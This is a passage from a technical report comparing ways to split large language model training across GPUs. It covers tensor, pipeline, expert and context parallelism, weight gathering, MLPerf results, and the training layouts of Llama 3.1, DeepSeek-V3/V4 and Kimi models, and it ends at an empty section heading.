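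Models of up to 18 billion parameters used tensor parallelism within one server and no pipeline. Larger ones kept eight-way tensor parallelism and added pipeline stages, from two at 39 billion parameters to 64 at 1 trillion. An experiment with a 162-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs shows why. Eight-way tensor parallelism with eight pipeline stages was fastest, because a wider tensor group had to send activations over InfiniBand and a longer pipeline spent more time idle. Poor combinations ran at as little as half the speed of good ones.

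Tensor parallelism also slowed training inside the server. Narayanan and colleagues gradually replaced data parallelism with tensor parallelism on a 5.9-billion-parameter model with a large batch. The GPUs exchanged more data and worked on smaller matrices, so throughput per GPU fell. Tensor parallelism therefore slows training when the batch is large enough to give every GPU plenty of sequences.

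The situation changes when the batch is too small for the cluster. Narayanan and colleagues trained a model the size of GPT-3 with a fixed batch of 1,536 sequences on more and more GPUs. They compared 3D parallelism with ZeRO-3, here without tensor parallelism:

| GPUs | ZeRO-3: TFLOP/s per GPU | ZeRO-3: days for 300 billion tokens | 3D: TFLOP/s per GPU | 3D: days for 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
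| 384 | 144 | 90 | 153 | 84 |
| 768 | 88 | 74 | 149 | 43 |
| 1,536 | 44 | 74 | 141 | 23 |

ZeRO-3 trained no faster on 1,536 GPUs than on 768. At 1,536, each GPU processed a single sequence of 2,048 tokens. For that amount of text, Lamy-Poirier's formula for sharded weights gives about 1,000 FLOP per byte, so fetching the weights over InfiniBand takes around six times as long as the arithmetic in the forward pass. 3D parallelism kept most of its speed per GPU because its heavy traffic stayed on NVLink.

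These measurements agree well with Lamy-Poirier on training time. With 3D parallelism, 1,536 GPUs finished training 3.7 times as fast as 384 and used about 10 percent more GPU-days. With ZeRO-3, 1,536 GPUs used more than three times as many GPU-days as 384. But at 384 GPUs the two methods used nearly the same number of GPU-days, so a developer who could wait for the smaller cluster to finish had little to gain from tensor parallelism. The test also changed tensor and pipeline parallelism together, so it cannot separate their effects.

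### Storing activations instead of recomputing them

Full activation checkpointing adds a third to the arithmetic and is necessary only when the activations don't fit in GPU memory. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to avoid most of this recomputation.

Ordinary tensor parallelism splits the activations inside each block of a layer, but between blocks every GPU in the group keeps an identical copy. With sequence parallelism, each GPU keeps only its own share of the tokens between blocks, and the group gathers the full set just before the next multiplication. This adds almost no traffic, because an all-reduce already consists of summing and scattering the pieces and then gathering them, and sequence parallelism only does these two steps at different times.

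The other method, selective recomputation, discards only the attention scores, which take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic to rebuild. For a model the size of GPT-3, recomputing them adds 2.7 percent to the number of floating-point operations.

Let *T* be the number of tokens in a microbatch, *d* the width, *t* the degree of tensor parallelism, *H* the number of attention heads and *L* the sequence length. The activations of one layer then need this many bytes:

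```
tensor parallelism alone:         T·d · (10 + 24/t + 5HL/(d·t))
with sequence parallelism:        T·d · (34/t + 5HL/(d·t))
with selective recomputation too: T·d · 34/t
full recomputation:               T·d · 2
```

For GPT-3's dimensions and eight-way tensor parallelism, the brackets come to 23, 14.25, 4.25 and 2. With one sequence per microbatch, a GPU in the first pipeline stage would need about 56 GB for activations under tensor parallelism alone, 10 GB with both methods and 5 GB with full recomputation (new calculations). When 64 GPUs share the model, the weights, gradients and optimizer state take at least another 33 GB per GPU, so an 80 GB A100 cannot store everything with tensor parallelism alone.

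Korthikanti and colleagues timed four models with 22 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Training with sequence parallelism and selective recomputation ran 29 to 32 percent faster than with full recomputation. For the trillion-parameter model on 512 A100s, the time per step fell from 94 to 71 seconds, and utilization reached 56 percent. These runs used no data parallelism. In a test that did, a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 GPUs reached 54 percent utilization, compared with 42 percent with full recomputation.

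Lamy-Poirier's very low memory figures assume full recomputation, which adds arithmetic. In the GPT-3 example, using about 5 GB more per GPU speeds up training by roughly 30 percent. That is little next to an A100's 80 GB, which fits his view that memory capacity was not scarce in 2021. But a chip built with only the few gigabytes that his fastest design needs would train about a quarter slower, and the run would need correspondingly more GPU-days.

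### A trillion parameters on Frontier

Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, tried the same kind of layout on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with different links. Each server has four AMD MI250X cards, and each card has two chips that software treats as separate GPUs, so a server has eight GPUs with 64 GB of memory each. The two chips on a card exchange data at 200 GB/s in each direction, chips on different cards in the same server at 100 GB/s, and chips in different servers at 25 GB/s.

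For the trillion-parameter model, Dash and colleagues again chose eight-way tensor parallelism and 64 pipeline stages. Each GPU reached 61 TFLOP/s, or 32 percent of its peak, compared with 52 percent for the similar model on Selene. Slower links explain only part of the gap. By the corrected formula for tensor parallelism, exchanging activations at 100 GB/s adds about 13 percent to this model's computing time, compared with 7 percent on A100s (calculated for this report). The rest of the gap probably comes from the chips and from the software, which Nvidia wrote for its own GPUs and the Oak Ridge team had to adapt.

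In a separate test with a 1.4-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, speed fell as the degree of tensor parallelism rose from one to eight. Lockwood, in *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier*, interprets the measurements as showing that speed halves once a tensor crosses from one group of fast links to another. This is a harsh test because the small model's layers are only about 2,100 wide, so its ratio of traffic to arithmetic is around 12 times that of the trillion-parameter model.

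Lockwood also corrects news reports that the team had trained a trillion-parameter model, since the run lasted only ten steps. He disagrees with Lamy-Poirier about memory, writing that HBM capacity "almost always" limits training. His own estimates suggest the opposite, at least for training from scratch. The model needs 256 to 384 of Frontier's GPUs to fit in memory, but 3,072 GPUs running at full speed would need 107 days to train it on 1 trillion tokens and almost ten years to train it on 30 trillion.

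Dash and colleagues measured no loss of speed per GPU from 1,024 to 3,072 GPUs when the batch grew in proportion. With the total batch fixed at about 8,000 sequences, efficiency was 87 percent at 3,072 GPUs. They name the need for large batches as a major obstacle to using much more of Frontier, since the largest batch they knew of for training an openly released model was 16 million tokens, or about 8,000 of their sequences. With eight GPUs sharing each sequence, that batch could occupy at most 64,000 GPUs, fewer than the 75,264 that Lockwood counts there. The same limit on batch size led Lamy-Poirier to tensor parallelism.

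### Gathering weights inside a 72-GPU domain

Fan and colleagues used a different method on Nvidia's GB300 racks in November 2026. Each GPU had about 298 GB of HBM, and nine times as much bandwidth inside its 72-GPU domain as outside it. Each GPU stored 1/64 of every large dense weight matrix and gathered the rest over NVLink just before use. The same 64 GPUs divided the experts among themselves, and each expert's weights were split across four or eight domains.

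None of the speed tests used tensor parallelism in the strict sense (its degree was always one), including those of the 3D-parallel layout used for comparison. The fast interconnect domain carried weights and expert traffic, and Lamy-Poirier's argument for NVLink does not rest on either.

Most of their engineering concerns the moment at which a GPU fetches each weight. Common software for parameter sharding ties the fetches to a whole block of a layer, so the first multiplication waits until the weights for all the others have arrived. Fan and colleagues tie each fetch to a single multiplication instead. For an expert with two matrices, W1 and W2, the difference looks like this:

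```
by block:            [ fetch W1 + W2 ][ multiply W1 ][ multiply W2 ]

by multiplication:   [ fetch W1 ][ multiply W1 ][ multiply W2 ]
                                 [ fetch W2   ]
```

In the second schedule, each multiplication waits only for its own matrix. The GPU starts fetching W2 as soon as W1 has arrived, so it fetches W2 while multiplying by W1. In steady running, it also fetches W1 during an earlier multiplication.

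The GPU needs to fetch dense weights only one matrix ahead, while it must fetch expert weights from other racks a full block ahead. Separate request queues for W1 and W2 stop one from delaying the other. All the experts on a GPU that take part in the same multiplication share a single transfer, so the fixed start-up delay occurs once instead of once per expert.

The backward pass leaves more time to fetch weights than the forward pass. It has two multiplications for each matrix, one for the gradient to pass back and one for the gradient of the weights, and only the first uses the weights. The GPU can therefore release the matrix after the first multiplication and fetch the next matrix while both multiplications run.

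Fan and colleagues measured the effect of removing these features, using proxies (versions with fewer layers) of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and an internal Nvidia model with 2 trillion parameters. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, speed fell by 12 percent without the separate queues, 16 percent without individual waiting, 8 percent without the shared transfers and 20 percent with all three removed. The internal model slowed by only 6 percent, probably in part because each of its experts handles more tokens and so has more arithmetic to do during the fetches.

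On 256 GPUs, the new method was 5 to 25 percent faster than Nvidia's older sharding software, Megatron-FSDP, across three mixture-of-experts models. On 1,024 GPUs, its lead grew to 55 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With Megatron-FSDP, GPUs spent more and more time waiting for the last member of a group to begin a fetch, the same kind of delay that Devraj and colleagues measured within a single server. PyTorch's own sharding software was only 4 percent behind the new method on a DeepSeek-V3 proxy, but it used more memory.

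### The run at 13 exaFLOP/s

The largest test ran the full 2-trillion-parameter model, which uses 130 billion parameters per token, on 12,288 GPUs without pipeline parallelism. It reached 13.0 exaFLOP/s, or 1,060 TFLOP/s per GPU. That is about 21 percent of the GB300's peak in 8-bit arithmetic, so the links are far from the only limit on these chips' speed. Speed per GPU fell by less than 2 percent between 4,096 and 12,288 GPUs, with one 8,192-token sequence on each GPU.

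At this rate, training a model with 2 trillion stored parameters on 25 trillion tokens would take about 17 days (a new calculation) without tensor parallelism, if the developer can use the batch.

The test's main weakness is its batch size. With one sequence on each of 12,288 GPUs, each step processes about 100 million tokens. For a run of 25 trillion training tokens, the formula from Zhang and colleagues puts the critical batch size near 34 million tokens, and only DeepSeek's formula gives a best size above 100 million. If 34 million is right, the 2018 equation implies that a run with 100-million-token batches needs roughly twice as many tokens to reach the same loss as one at the critical size. The test used the Muon optimizer, which may tolerate larger batches. But it measured arithmetic per second, so it cannot show how much of that arithmetic would have shortened a full run.

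A developer can also keep the batch smaller by giving each GPU fewer tokens. Fan and colleagues can divide one sequence among several GPUs without sharing any weight multiplication between them, because those multiplications treat each token separately. Only attention has to exchange data between the parts. This weakens Lamy-Poirier's argument that tensor parallelism is the main way left to shrink the batch once every GPU or group has one sequence. But with fewer tokens, each GPU has less arithmetic to overlap with the fetches, and at some point the formula for the best degree of tensor parallelism would favour sharing the multiplications again.

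Very long sequences strain the links between GPUs. On 512 GPUs, Fan and colleagues lengthened the sequences from 8,192 to about 1 million tokens while keeping the total batch constant. Speed per GPU fell from 1,258 to 883 TFLOP/s, and the time per step grew seven-fold, mostly because attention required more arithmetic. At the longest setting, each sequence was split across GPUs in two domains, and almost none of the communication between its parts overlapped with computation. Memory use stayed between 272 and 290 GB per GPU, nearly filling the largest memory that Nvidia then sold in this class of chip.

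### Why the pipeline lost

Fan and colleagues also compared the method with a tuned 3D-parallel layout on the DeepSeek-V4-Pro proxy, which has 30 layers instead of 61. The 3D layout had four pipeline stages and spread the experts over 64 GPUs. The method was 1.27 to 1.31 times as fast as the 3D layout on 256 to 1,024 GPUs.

The pipeline idled more than the usual formula predicts because its stages were uneven. With four separate groups of layers on each GPU, the formula gives an idle time of only 4.5 percent of a step. But the last stage needed 20 percent more computing time than the average, and a pipeline can only run as fast as its slowest stage. GPUs in the first stage spent 29 percent of each step on pipeline transfers and waiting. The new method did slightly more computing per GPU, and its GPUs waited on weight fetches for 8 percent of each step and on gradient traffic for 5 percent,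 but its step was 20 percent shorter than the pipeline's.

It is less clear how far this holds for full-size models. The last stage of a pipeline also computes the final predictions, and this extra work is a larger share of the total in a model with half its layers removed. Nvidia had already shown in June 2026 that it could cut such an imbalance to less than 1 percent in the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark by rearranging the layers and using faster 8-bit arithmetic for the output step, which saved 4 percent of the total time. Larger batches also help a pipeline. When Fan and colleagues raised the batch from about 1,000 to 8,000 sequences, the new method's lead shrank from 26 to 16 percent.

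The result is therefore good evidence that gathering weights over fast links can match or beat a pipeline, but the exact margin depends on how carefully the pipeline is balanced. It gives no direct evidence about tensor parallelism, because neither setup used it.

### Speed bought with memory

The new method won this comparison only when it had a lot of memory to work with. On 256 GPUs, with the total batch fixed, Fan and colleagues ran both methods with microbatches of one and two sequences:

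| Method | Sequences per microbatch | TFLOP/s per GPU | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering weights | 1 | 601 | 169 GB |
| Gathering weights | 2 | 944 | 247 GB |
| 3D parallelism | 1 | 743 | 191 GB |
| 3D parallelism | 2 | 698 | 285 GB |

Doubling the microbatch made the new method 57 percent faster, because each fetch of the weights then served twice as many tokens and could overlap with twice as much computation. It also raised memory use by 78 GB per GPU. The pipeline became slower with larger microbatches because it had fewer of them to keep its stages busy. With one sequence per microbatch, the new method was slower than the pipeline.

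A GPU with 180 GB, such as the B200, could run the new method only at the slower setting. Memory capacity therefore limited speed in a realistic test with hundreds of modern GPUs, even though the model fitted at the smaller setting. This counts against Lamy-Poirier's claim about capacity. A test of a dense model spread thinly over thousands of A100s would not have shown this limit. The extra 78 GB also saves money if it adds less than 57 percent to the price of a GPU-day.

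The same numbers give a rough estimate of the GPU-days a shorter run would need. If a developer doubles the number of GPUs and gives each GPU one sequence per step instead of two, and speed per GPU falls as it did in the test, the run finishes about 1.27 times as fast and uses 57 percent more GPU-days (calculated for this report). Lamy-Poirier's point still holds in that case, because the limit is then how thinly the work can be spread across GPUs.

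When the NVLink switches added up the gradients, the GPUs no longer needed separate buffers for each other's data. In tests on the proxy for the 2-trillion-parameter model, this cut memory use by 20 to 24 percent and made training 4 to 5 percent faster.

Weight gathering compared poorly with other methods in the ZeRO-3 test of 2021, unlike in these results, because the links were slower and each GPU processed less text. On the A100s, with one sequence per GPU, fetching the weights over InfiniBand took about six times as long as the arithmetic that could overlap with it. On the GB300s, with two longer sequences per GPU, the arithmetic takes about three times as long as a fetch over NVLink, as calculated earlier. Fast links among 64 GPUs made weight gathering quick, so fast interconnects are as important here as Lamy-Poirier argued they were for another kind of parallelism.

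### Eight-GPU and 72-GPU domains in MLPerf

None of the tests so far varies only the size of the domain. MLPerf Training, a public benchmark suite from the industry consortium MLCommons, has results from many different machines. It measures how fast systems train models to a target quality, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*.

The June 2026 round, v6.0, has two results on Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model with 8 billion parameters, that come close to the comparison. MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) collects statements from the participating companies. The cloud company CoreWeave trained the model in 16.54 minutes on 64 B200s, in eight-GPU servers connected by InfiniBand. Another cloud company, Lambda, took 11.59 minutes on 72 GB300s in a single rack. Per GPU, the rack was 1.27 times as fast.

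Other MLPerf results suggest that the domain may have contributed little or nothing to this lead:

| Comparison | What differs | Speed per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 64 B200s in eight servers, 72 GB300s in one rack | Domain size, chip, number of GPUs, company | 1.27× |
| GB200 racks, GB300 racks | Chip | up to 1.6× |
| GB300 racks, Vera Rubin racks | Chip and link speed | 1.4× to 2× |
| GB300 racks, three months apart | Software | 1.27× |

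The second row comes from NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, which compares the two racks at the same scale, both with 72-GPU domains. The third comes from the November 2026 round, in which NVIDIA (2026) entered its next-generation chip, Vera Rubin, also in racks of 72. On Llama 3.1 8B, the new chip was 1.6 times as fast per GPU as the GB300. The last row is NVIDIA's measurement of DeepSeek-V3 training throughput, which rose from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s on unchanged hardware. Either a new chip or better software can therefore account for a factor of 1.27 with no change in domain size.

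Llama 3.1 8B is also a poor model for testing large domains. Its weights, gradients and optimizer state fit on one B200, so a developer with a large enough batch can train it with data parallelism alone. A trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, whose expert traffic fills the links, would be a better test.

Two results listed by MLCommons for training the small mixture-of-experts model GPT-OSS-20B use the same GPU, the B200. Lambda took 96.46 minutes with eight GPUs in one server, and CoreWeave took 26.98 minutes with 64 GPUs in eight servers. With eight times as many GPUs, training was only 3.6 times as fast. Slower links between servers may explain part of the shortfall, but large clusters also tend to use larger batches, which need more tokens to reach the target quality, and the two companies tuned their software separately.

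These settings can affect the result far more than hardware does. On a single GB300 rack, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) first trained Llama 3.1 405B to the target in 475 minutes. A shorter warm-up, the initial phase of training when updates are kept small, cut this to 158 minutes, and a smaller batch brought it down to 50. HPE submitted the faster results in MLPerf's open division, so they do not compete with the standard entries. A comparison of two domains by time to target would have to use the same batch size and settings as well as the same chip.

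Comparing GB200 with GB300 is more informative about memory than about domains. NVIDIA attributes the GB300's lead to a larger power budget and more HBM, and describes large mixture-of-experts training as "highly memory-bound". With more memory, developers can avoid recomputing layers and split the model among fewer GPUs, which reduces communication. NVIDIA sells the GB300 and does not separate the effect of memory from that of power, so the size of the memory effect is uncertain. The direction of the effect agrees with the microbatch test.

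MLPerf results also show the tradeoff between training time and cost for DeepSeek-V3, a large mixture-of-experts model. MLCommons lists CoreWeave's times on GB300s as 5.54 minutes with 2,048 GPUs, 3.09 with 4,096 and 2.02 with 8,192. Going from 2,048 to 8,192 GPUs made the run 2.7 times as fast but used 46 percent more GPU-minutes, although CoreWeave calls the scaling near-linear.

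## Records of real training runs: how developers split their models

The MLPerf results come from runs that last minutes. A developer training a new model has to choose one layout and run it for weeks on whatever cluster is available, so developers' reports show which layouts worked in practice.

The next table compares three such runs. The figures for Llama 3.1 405B come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* and those for DeepSeek-V3 from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Its report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives the model's size. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on optimizers, gives the layout and the batch, and InfoQ (2025) gives the hardware.

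| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 405 billion | 671 billion | 1 trillion |
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion | 32 billion |
| GPUs | H100 | H800 | H800 |
| GPUs in one NVLink domain | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Tensor parallelism | 8-way | none | none |
| Pipeline stages | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Expert parallelism | none (dense) | 64-way, 8 servers | 16-way, 2 servers |
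| GPUs sharing one model | 128 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Largest batch | 17 million tokens | 63 million tokens | 67 million tokens |

All three developers split the layers into 16 stages, but the GPUs within a stage share the work differently. In the dense model, the eight GPUs of one server split every multiplication, while in the mixture-of-experts models the experts are divided among the GPUs of several servers.

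### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta arranged its parallelism methods by the network speed each one needs. Tensor parallelism needs the most, so it stays inside a server. Pipeline parallelism connects the 16 servers that share one copy of the model, and data parallelism connects the copies. Meta put data parallelism on the slowest part of the network because GPUs can fetch sharded weights in advance. Lockwood notes that tensor parallelism accounts for over 75 percent of all bytes moved in 3D parallelism.

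Meta kept tensor parallelism within a single server, even though each rack in its cluster held two servers under one switch. Ethernet gave each GPU 50 GB/s in each direction, a ninth of its NVLink bandwidth. Within each group of 3,072 GPUs, all the GPUs could communicate at full speed, but the links between groups had only a seventh of the capacity needed for that.

Meta trained its smaller Llama 3 models over InfiniBand and tuned its Ethernet and InfiniBand networks until they performed equally well. This supports Lamy-Poirier's argument that Ethernet can replace InfiniBand between servers.

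The run also sat exactly at the limit that Lamy-Poirier described. A batch of 17 million tokens contains 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens. With eight GPUs sharing each multiplication, his formula for the largest useful cluster gives

```
2,048 sequences × 8 GPUs = 16,384 GPUs
```

which is the number Meta used. Without tensor parallelism, the same batch could have occupied only 2,048 GPUs, and at the same speed per GPU the run would have taken about a year and a half instead of 67 days (a new calculation). Of the three runs, this one gives his claim about training time the strongest support.

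Meta could have relaxed the limit with a larger batch. A batch of 63 million tokens, the size DeepSeek chose, would have occupied 7,680 GPUs without tensor parallelism, and the run would have taken nearly five months. However, the model might have learned less from each token.

Saving memory was another reason for Meta to use tensor parallelism. With 16 pipeline stages and no further splitting, each GPU would hold about 25 billion parameters. Their 16-bit weights would take 51 GB of an H100's 80 GB, before counting gradients or activations. Eight-way tensor parallelism cuts this to about 6 GB. Meta also needed more memory because it trained on 8,192-token sequences without recomputing activations. The layout helped with both speed and memory, and the record does not show which mattered more to Meta's engineers.

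The pipeline probably reduced GPU utilization a good deal. Each group of 128 GPUs received 16 sequences per step, so in an ordinary 16-stage pipeline each GPU would have been idle for 15/16 as long as it computed. Meta gave each GPU several separate groups of layers, which divides the idle time by the number of groups. A GPU held only about eight layers, and so at most about eight groups, which means the idle time was still at least 12 percent of the computing time (this report's calculation). Meta also wrote a schedule between the ordinary one and the breadth-first schedule from Lamy-Poirier's 2022 paper, and adjusted it to balance memory use against communication.

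For a later stage of training, Meta lengthened the sequences to 131,072 tokens, which left only 128 in each batch. It kept all 16,384 GPUs in use by splitting every sequence among 16 groups of eight GPUs, a method called context parallelism. Utilization fell only from 41 to 38 percent. Context parallelism thus filled part of the role that Lamy-Poirier assigned to tensor parallelism.

At 400 TFLOP/s per GPU, the whole run takes about 26 million GPU-hours, a figure calculated for this report that leaves out lost time. Faulty GPUs and HBM errors caused nearly half of the interruptions that Meta counted, and network switches and cables caused 8 percent.

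### DeepSeek-V3 and the slower links of the H800

The H800, which Nvidia built to satisfy export regulations, comes close to a natural experiment on fast links. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that it resembles the H100 but has 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth instead of 900, counting both directions. It does 16-bit arithmetic as fast as the H100, and each GPU in DeepSeek's cluster had the same network connection as the GPUs in Meta's, 50 GB/s in each direction. NVLink was therefore four times as fast as the network between servers in DeepSeek's cluster, compared with nine times in Meta's.

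Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because it is inefficient over the slower NVLink. DeepSeek does split attention across four GPUs when running the model for users, because that shortens response times.

The bandwidth formulas show roughly how much the slower links matter. The table gives the time spent exchanging activations as a share of computing time, calculated for this report assuming peak 16-bit speed and no overlap between communication and computation.

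| | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, each layer split among 8 GPUs | 21% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3, each expert split between 2 GPUs | 48% | 107% |

For a wide dense model, the H800 more than doubles the overhead of eight-way tensor parallelism and pushes it well past the 25 percent that Lamy-Poirier accepted. For DeepSeek-V3, the overhead exceeds that limit even on an H100 with only two GPUs, because the experts have an inner size of 2,048. DeepSeek would have had good reason to avoid tensor parallelism in the experts on either chip, so the choice of a mixture-of-experts model matters more here than the choice of GPU.

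DeepSeek also didn't need tensor parallelism to finish quickly. Its batch contained 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens, more than seven for each of its 2,048 GPUs. At the measured speed of 273 billion tokens a day, pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 54 days. According to Zhao and colleagues, the network design could have connected up to 16,384 GPUs, but policy and regulatory constraints kept the cluster to about 2,000.

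The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* adds that careful memory savings made it possible to train without "costly" tensor parallelism. The GPUs recomputed the results of a few quick operations instead of storing them, kept many activations as 8-bit numbers, and held part of the optimizer state in 16 bits instead of 32. For DeepSeek, then, tensor parallelism was mainly a way to fit the model in memory, and it found more efficient ways to do so. Memory was tight enough to require these savings, even though the 2,048 GPUs were about 12 times as many as needed to hold the model's weights, gradients and optimizer state.

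### How DeepSeek hid the expert traffic

Expert parallelism across eight servers puts heavy traffic on the slow network. If communication and computation did not overlap, they would take about the same amount of time. DeepSeek changed both its software and its model to deal with this.

The software change, DualPipe, pairs the forward pass of one microbatch with the backward pass of another, so that the links carry data for one while the GPU computes for the other. In simplified form, with microbatch A going forward and B going backward:

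```
GPU computes:   [ A attention  ][ B experts     ][ A experts      ][ B attention ]
links carry:    [ B to experts ][ A to experts  ][ B back         ][ A back      ]
```

DualPipe feeds microbatches into the pipeline from both ends so that both kinds of work are available at once. Each GPU therefore handles two stages and holds two sets of weights. DeepSeek had enough memory for this because it spread the experts over 64 GPUs. Zhao and colleagues measured the overlapped phase at 14.0 of the 19.9 seconds in each step. Pipeline idle time took another 2.1 seconds, or about 10 percent.

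The change to the model restricts the router. Each token uses eight of the 256 experts, and if those eight were in eight different servers, its activations would cross the network eight times. DeepSeek placed 32 experts in each server and limited each token to experts in at most four servers. The activations cross the network once per server, and NVLink then passes them to the right GPUs. NVLink delivers about 160 GB/s in practice, 3.2 times the speed of the network, so it can supply an average of 3.2 experts per server without slowing the transfer. DeepSeek calculated that a token could use 13 experts for the same network traffic.

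To handle this forwarding, DeepSeek reserved 20 of the H800's 132 computing units, about 15 percent, and it has asked chip makers for separate hardware to do the job. The reserved units are probably the design's clearest measurable overhead, but slower NVLink isn't the only reason for them, since an H100 cluster that spread experts over several servers would also have to forward data.

The DeepSeek-V3 run still reached a utilization close to Meta's. Zhao and colleagues report 43.7 percent, or 38.9 percent excluding attention from each token to later ones, which the model never uses. DeepSeek-V3 took about a tenth as much arithmetic and about a tenth as many GPU-hours per token as Llama 3.1 405B. The two runs therefore used nearly the same GPU time per unit of arithmetic, despite DeepSeek's much slower NVLink.

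That equality makes DeepSeek's run look more efficient than it was, however. Both developers measure utilization against the peak speed of 16-bit arithmetic, but DeepSeek did most of its multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic, which can run twice as fast. Against the 8-bit peak, its utilization was about 22 percent, similar to what Nvidia's largest GB300 test reached. Either the links or some other overhead kept DeepSeek from getting the full benefit of the faster arithmetic, but the published measurements do not show which.

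### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, its next large model, on 33 trillion tokens, which takes about three times as much arithmetic as V3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training framework built on V3's, again with an overlapped pipeline and expert parallelism. The changes it lists do not include tensor parallelism, and Nvidia's benchmark of a shortened version of the model did not use it. The paper's account of pretraining does not give the chip type, cluster size, GPU-hours or utilization.

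It does give the batch size, which is useful for estimating the limit on cluster size. DeepSeek started with small batches and enlarged them to 94.4 million tokens, or 23,040 sequences of 4,096 tokens. A batch that size could occupy 23,040 GPUs without tensor parallelism. On H100s at 40 percent utilization, that cluster would finish the training in about 12 days (calculated for this report). This agrees with the estimate, based on the critical batch size, that such a model can train quickly without tensor parallelism.

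A 94-million-token batch is also more than twice the critical size that the formula from Zhang and colleagues gives for this much text. V3's batch exceeded the formula by a similar factor, and DeepSeek trained V3 with AdamW rather than one of the newer optimizers that seem to tolerate large batches. Either the formula, which comes from small dense models, gives too low a limit for mixture-of-experts models, or DeepSeek accepted some wasted tokens in exchange for simpler parallelism. Either way, the 100-million-token batch in Nvidia's GB300 test looks less unrealistic than the formula implied.

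DeepSeek increased the sequence length during the run from 4,000 tokens to 1 million. A batch of 94.4 million tokens holds only 90 sequences of the maximum length, so DeepSeek used context parallelism, as Meta had.

DeepSeek trained most of V4's weights with Muon, an optimizer that makes it harder to split matrices across GPUs because it needs the complete gradient of a weight matrix to calculate the update. DeepSeek therefore assigned whole matrices to individual GPUs for the update. With tensor parallelism, GPUs would first have to reassemble the slices of each gradient, which adds traffic that an Adam run avoids.

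*DeepSeek-V4* also works out how fast links must be to hide expert traffic completely. The rough calculation for experts with two matrices and 16-bit numbers gave *h′* FLOP per byte, where *h′* is the inner size of the expert. DeepSeek's experts have three matrices, and tokens travel to them as 8-bit numbers, which doubles the figure:

```
FLOP per byte = 6 · d · h' / (3 · d) = 2h' = 6,144
```

At its peak 8-bit speed, a GB300 must do about 5,600 FLOP for each byte it sends over NVLink, or 50,000 for each byte it sends between racks, to avoid waiting on communication (new calculations). It can thus avoid waiting while the experts fit in one rack, but if they span several, it would need links between racks eight times as fast.

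DeepSeek concludes that bandwidth beyond this balance point brings diminishing returns, and advises chip makers against increasing it without limit. Lamy-Poirier, who called for fast links, set no such upper bound. DeepSeek's overlapping method made models run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, but DeepSeek did not measure its benefit in training.

Sul and colleagues report a similar change at the company behind the coding tool Cursor, where better software for expert traffic made production training on several racks of 72 GPUs 1.41 times as fast. Communication that the older software did not overlap with computation must therefore have taken up at least 29 percent of each step. Even in the largest NVLink domains, inefficient software can waste much of the benefit of the links.

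### Kimi K2 and Kimi K3

Pipeline and expert parallelism (16 × 16) use all 256 GPUs in each group of Kimi K2's layout, leaving none for tensor parallelism. Moonshot trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens. To estimate its training time, *Dion3* assumes 40 percent utilization on H100s, which it calls typical for mixture-of-experts models of this size. At that assumed utilization, the run would take about 2.1 million GPU-hours (calculated for this report), fewer than DeepSeek-V3's 2.8 million because K2 has fewer active parameters.

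Moonshot's next large model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the first open model of that size, according to the company's announcement (Kimi, 2026). Its weights, gradients and optimizer state alone would fill about 700 H100s, compared with 102 for Llama 3.1 405B (calculated for this report using the assumptions of Xu and colleagues). *Kimi K3* (2026) reports 104 billion active parameters, and each token uses 16 of 896 experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 6 of 384, so each token in K3 is sent to nearly three times as many experts.

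Outside programmers who reimplemented the design of Moonshot's *Kimi K3* describe experts that work on narrower, compressed activations, so each transfer carries fewer bytes. They also describe pipeline stages and context parallelism.

Moonshot also built a communication library, *MoonEP*, to handle uneven routing. It uses the router's choices to plan temporary copies of popular experts on other GPUs. Those GPUs fetch the weights before the experts run, and in the backward pass they send the gradients back to the GPUs that normally hold those experts. If each GPU starts with *S* tokens and each token uses *K* experts, every GPU processes exactly *S* × *K* expert inputs, however uneven the choices are.

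### Huawei Ascend and Google TPUs

There is much less evidence from chips other than Nvidia's. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports training all the parameters of the DeepSeek-V4 models on a Huawei Ascend SuperPOD, a large group of Huawei's accelerators. This was post-training, further training after pretraining, so it is closer to the fine-tuning case in which Lamy-Poirier expected memory problems to return.

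Based on the specifications that Xu and colleagues list for the Ascend 910C, about 250 chips with 128 GB of HBM each could hold DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights, gradients and optimizer state, but pretraining the model in 60 days at 40 percent utilization would take about 6,000 (new calculations). A successful post-training run therefore shows that the model can train on these chips, but it is little evidence of their utilization in a long pretraining run or of the best way to split the model across thousands of them. DeepSeek tested its overlapping method for expert traffic on Ascend as well as Nvidia chips, but again only for running the model.

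Google publishes the specifications of its TPUs, but Xu and colleagues note that it generally does not disclose the parameter counts or detailed architectures of its Gemini models. Without those details, outsiders cannot say how much tensor parallelism a Gemini run would need. Using the same method as for Nvidia's chips, Xu and colleagues estimate that training Llama 3.1 405B in 60 days would take about 40,000 TPU v5p chips or 7,900 of the newer TPU7x. These estimates assume 40 percent utilization and are not based on data from Google's runs.

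### Missing comparisons

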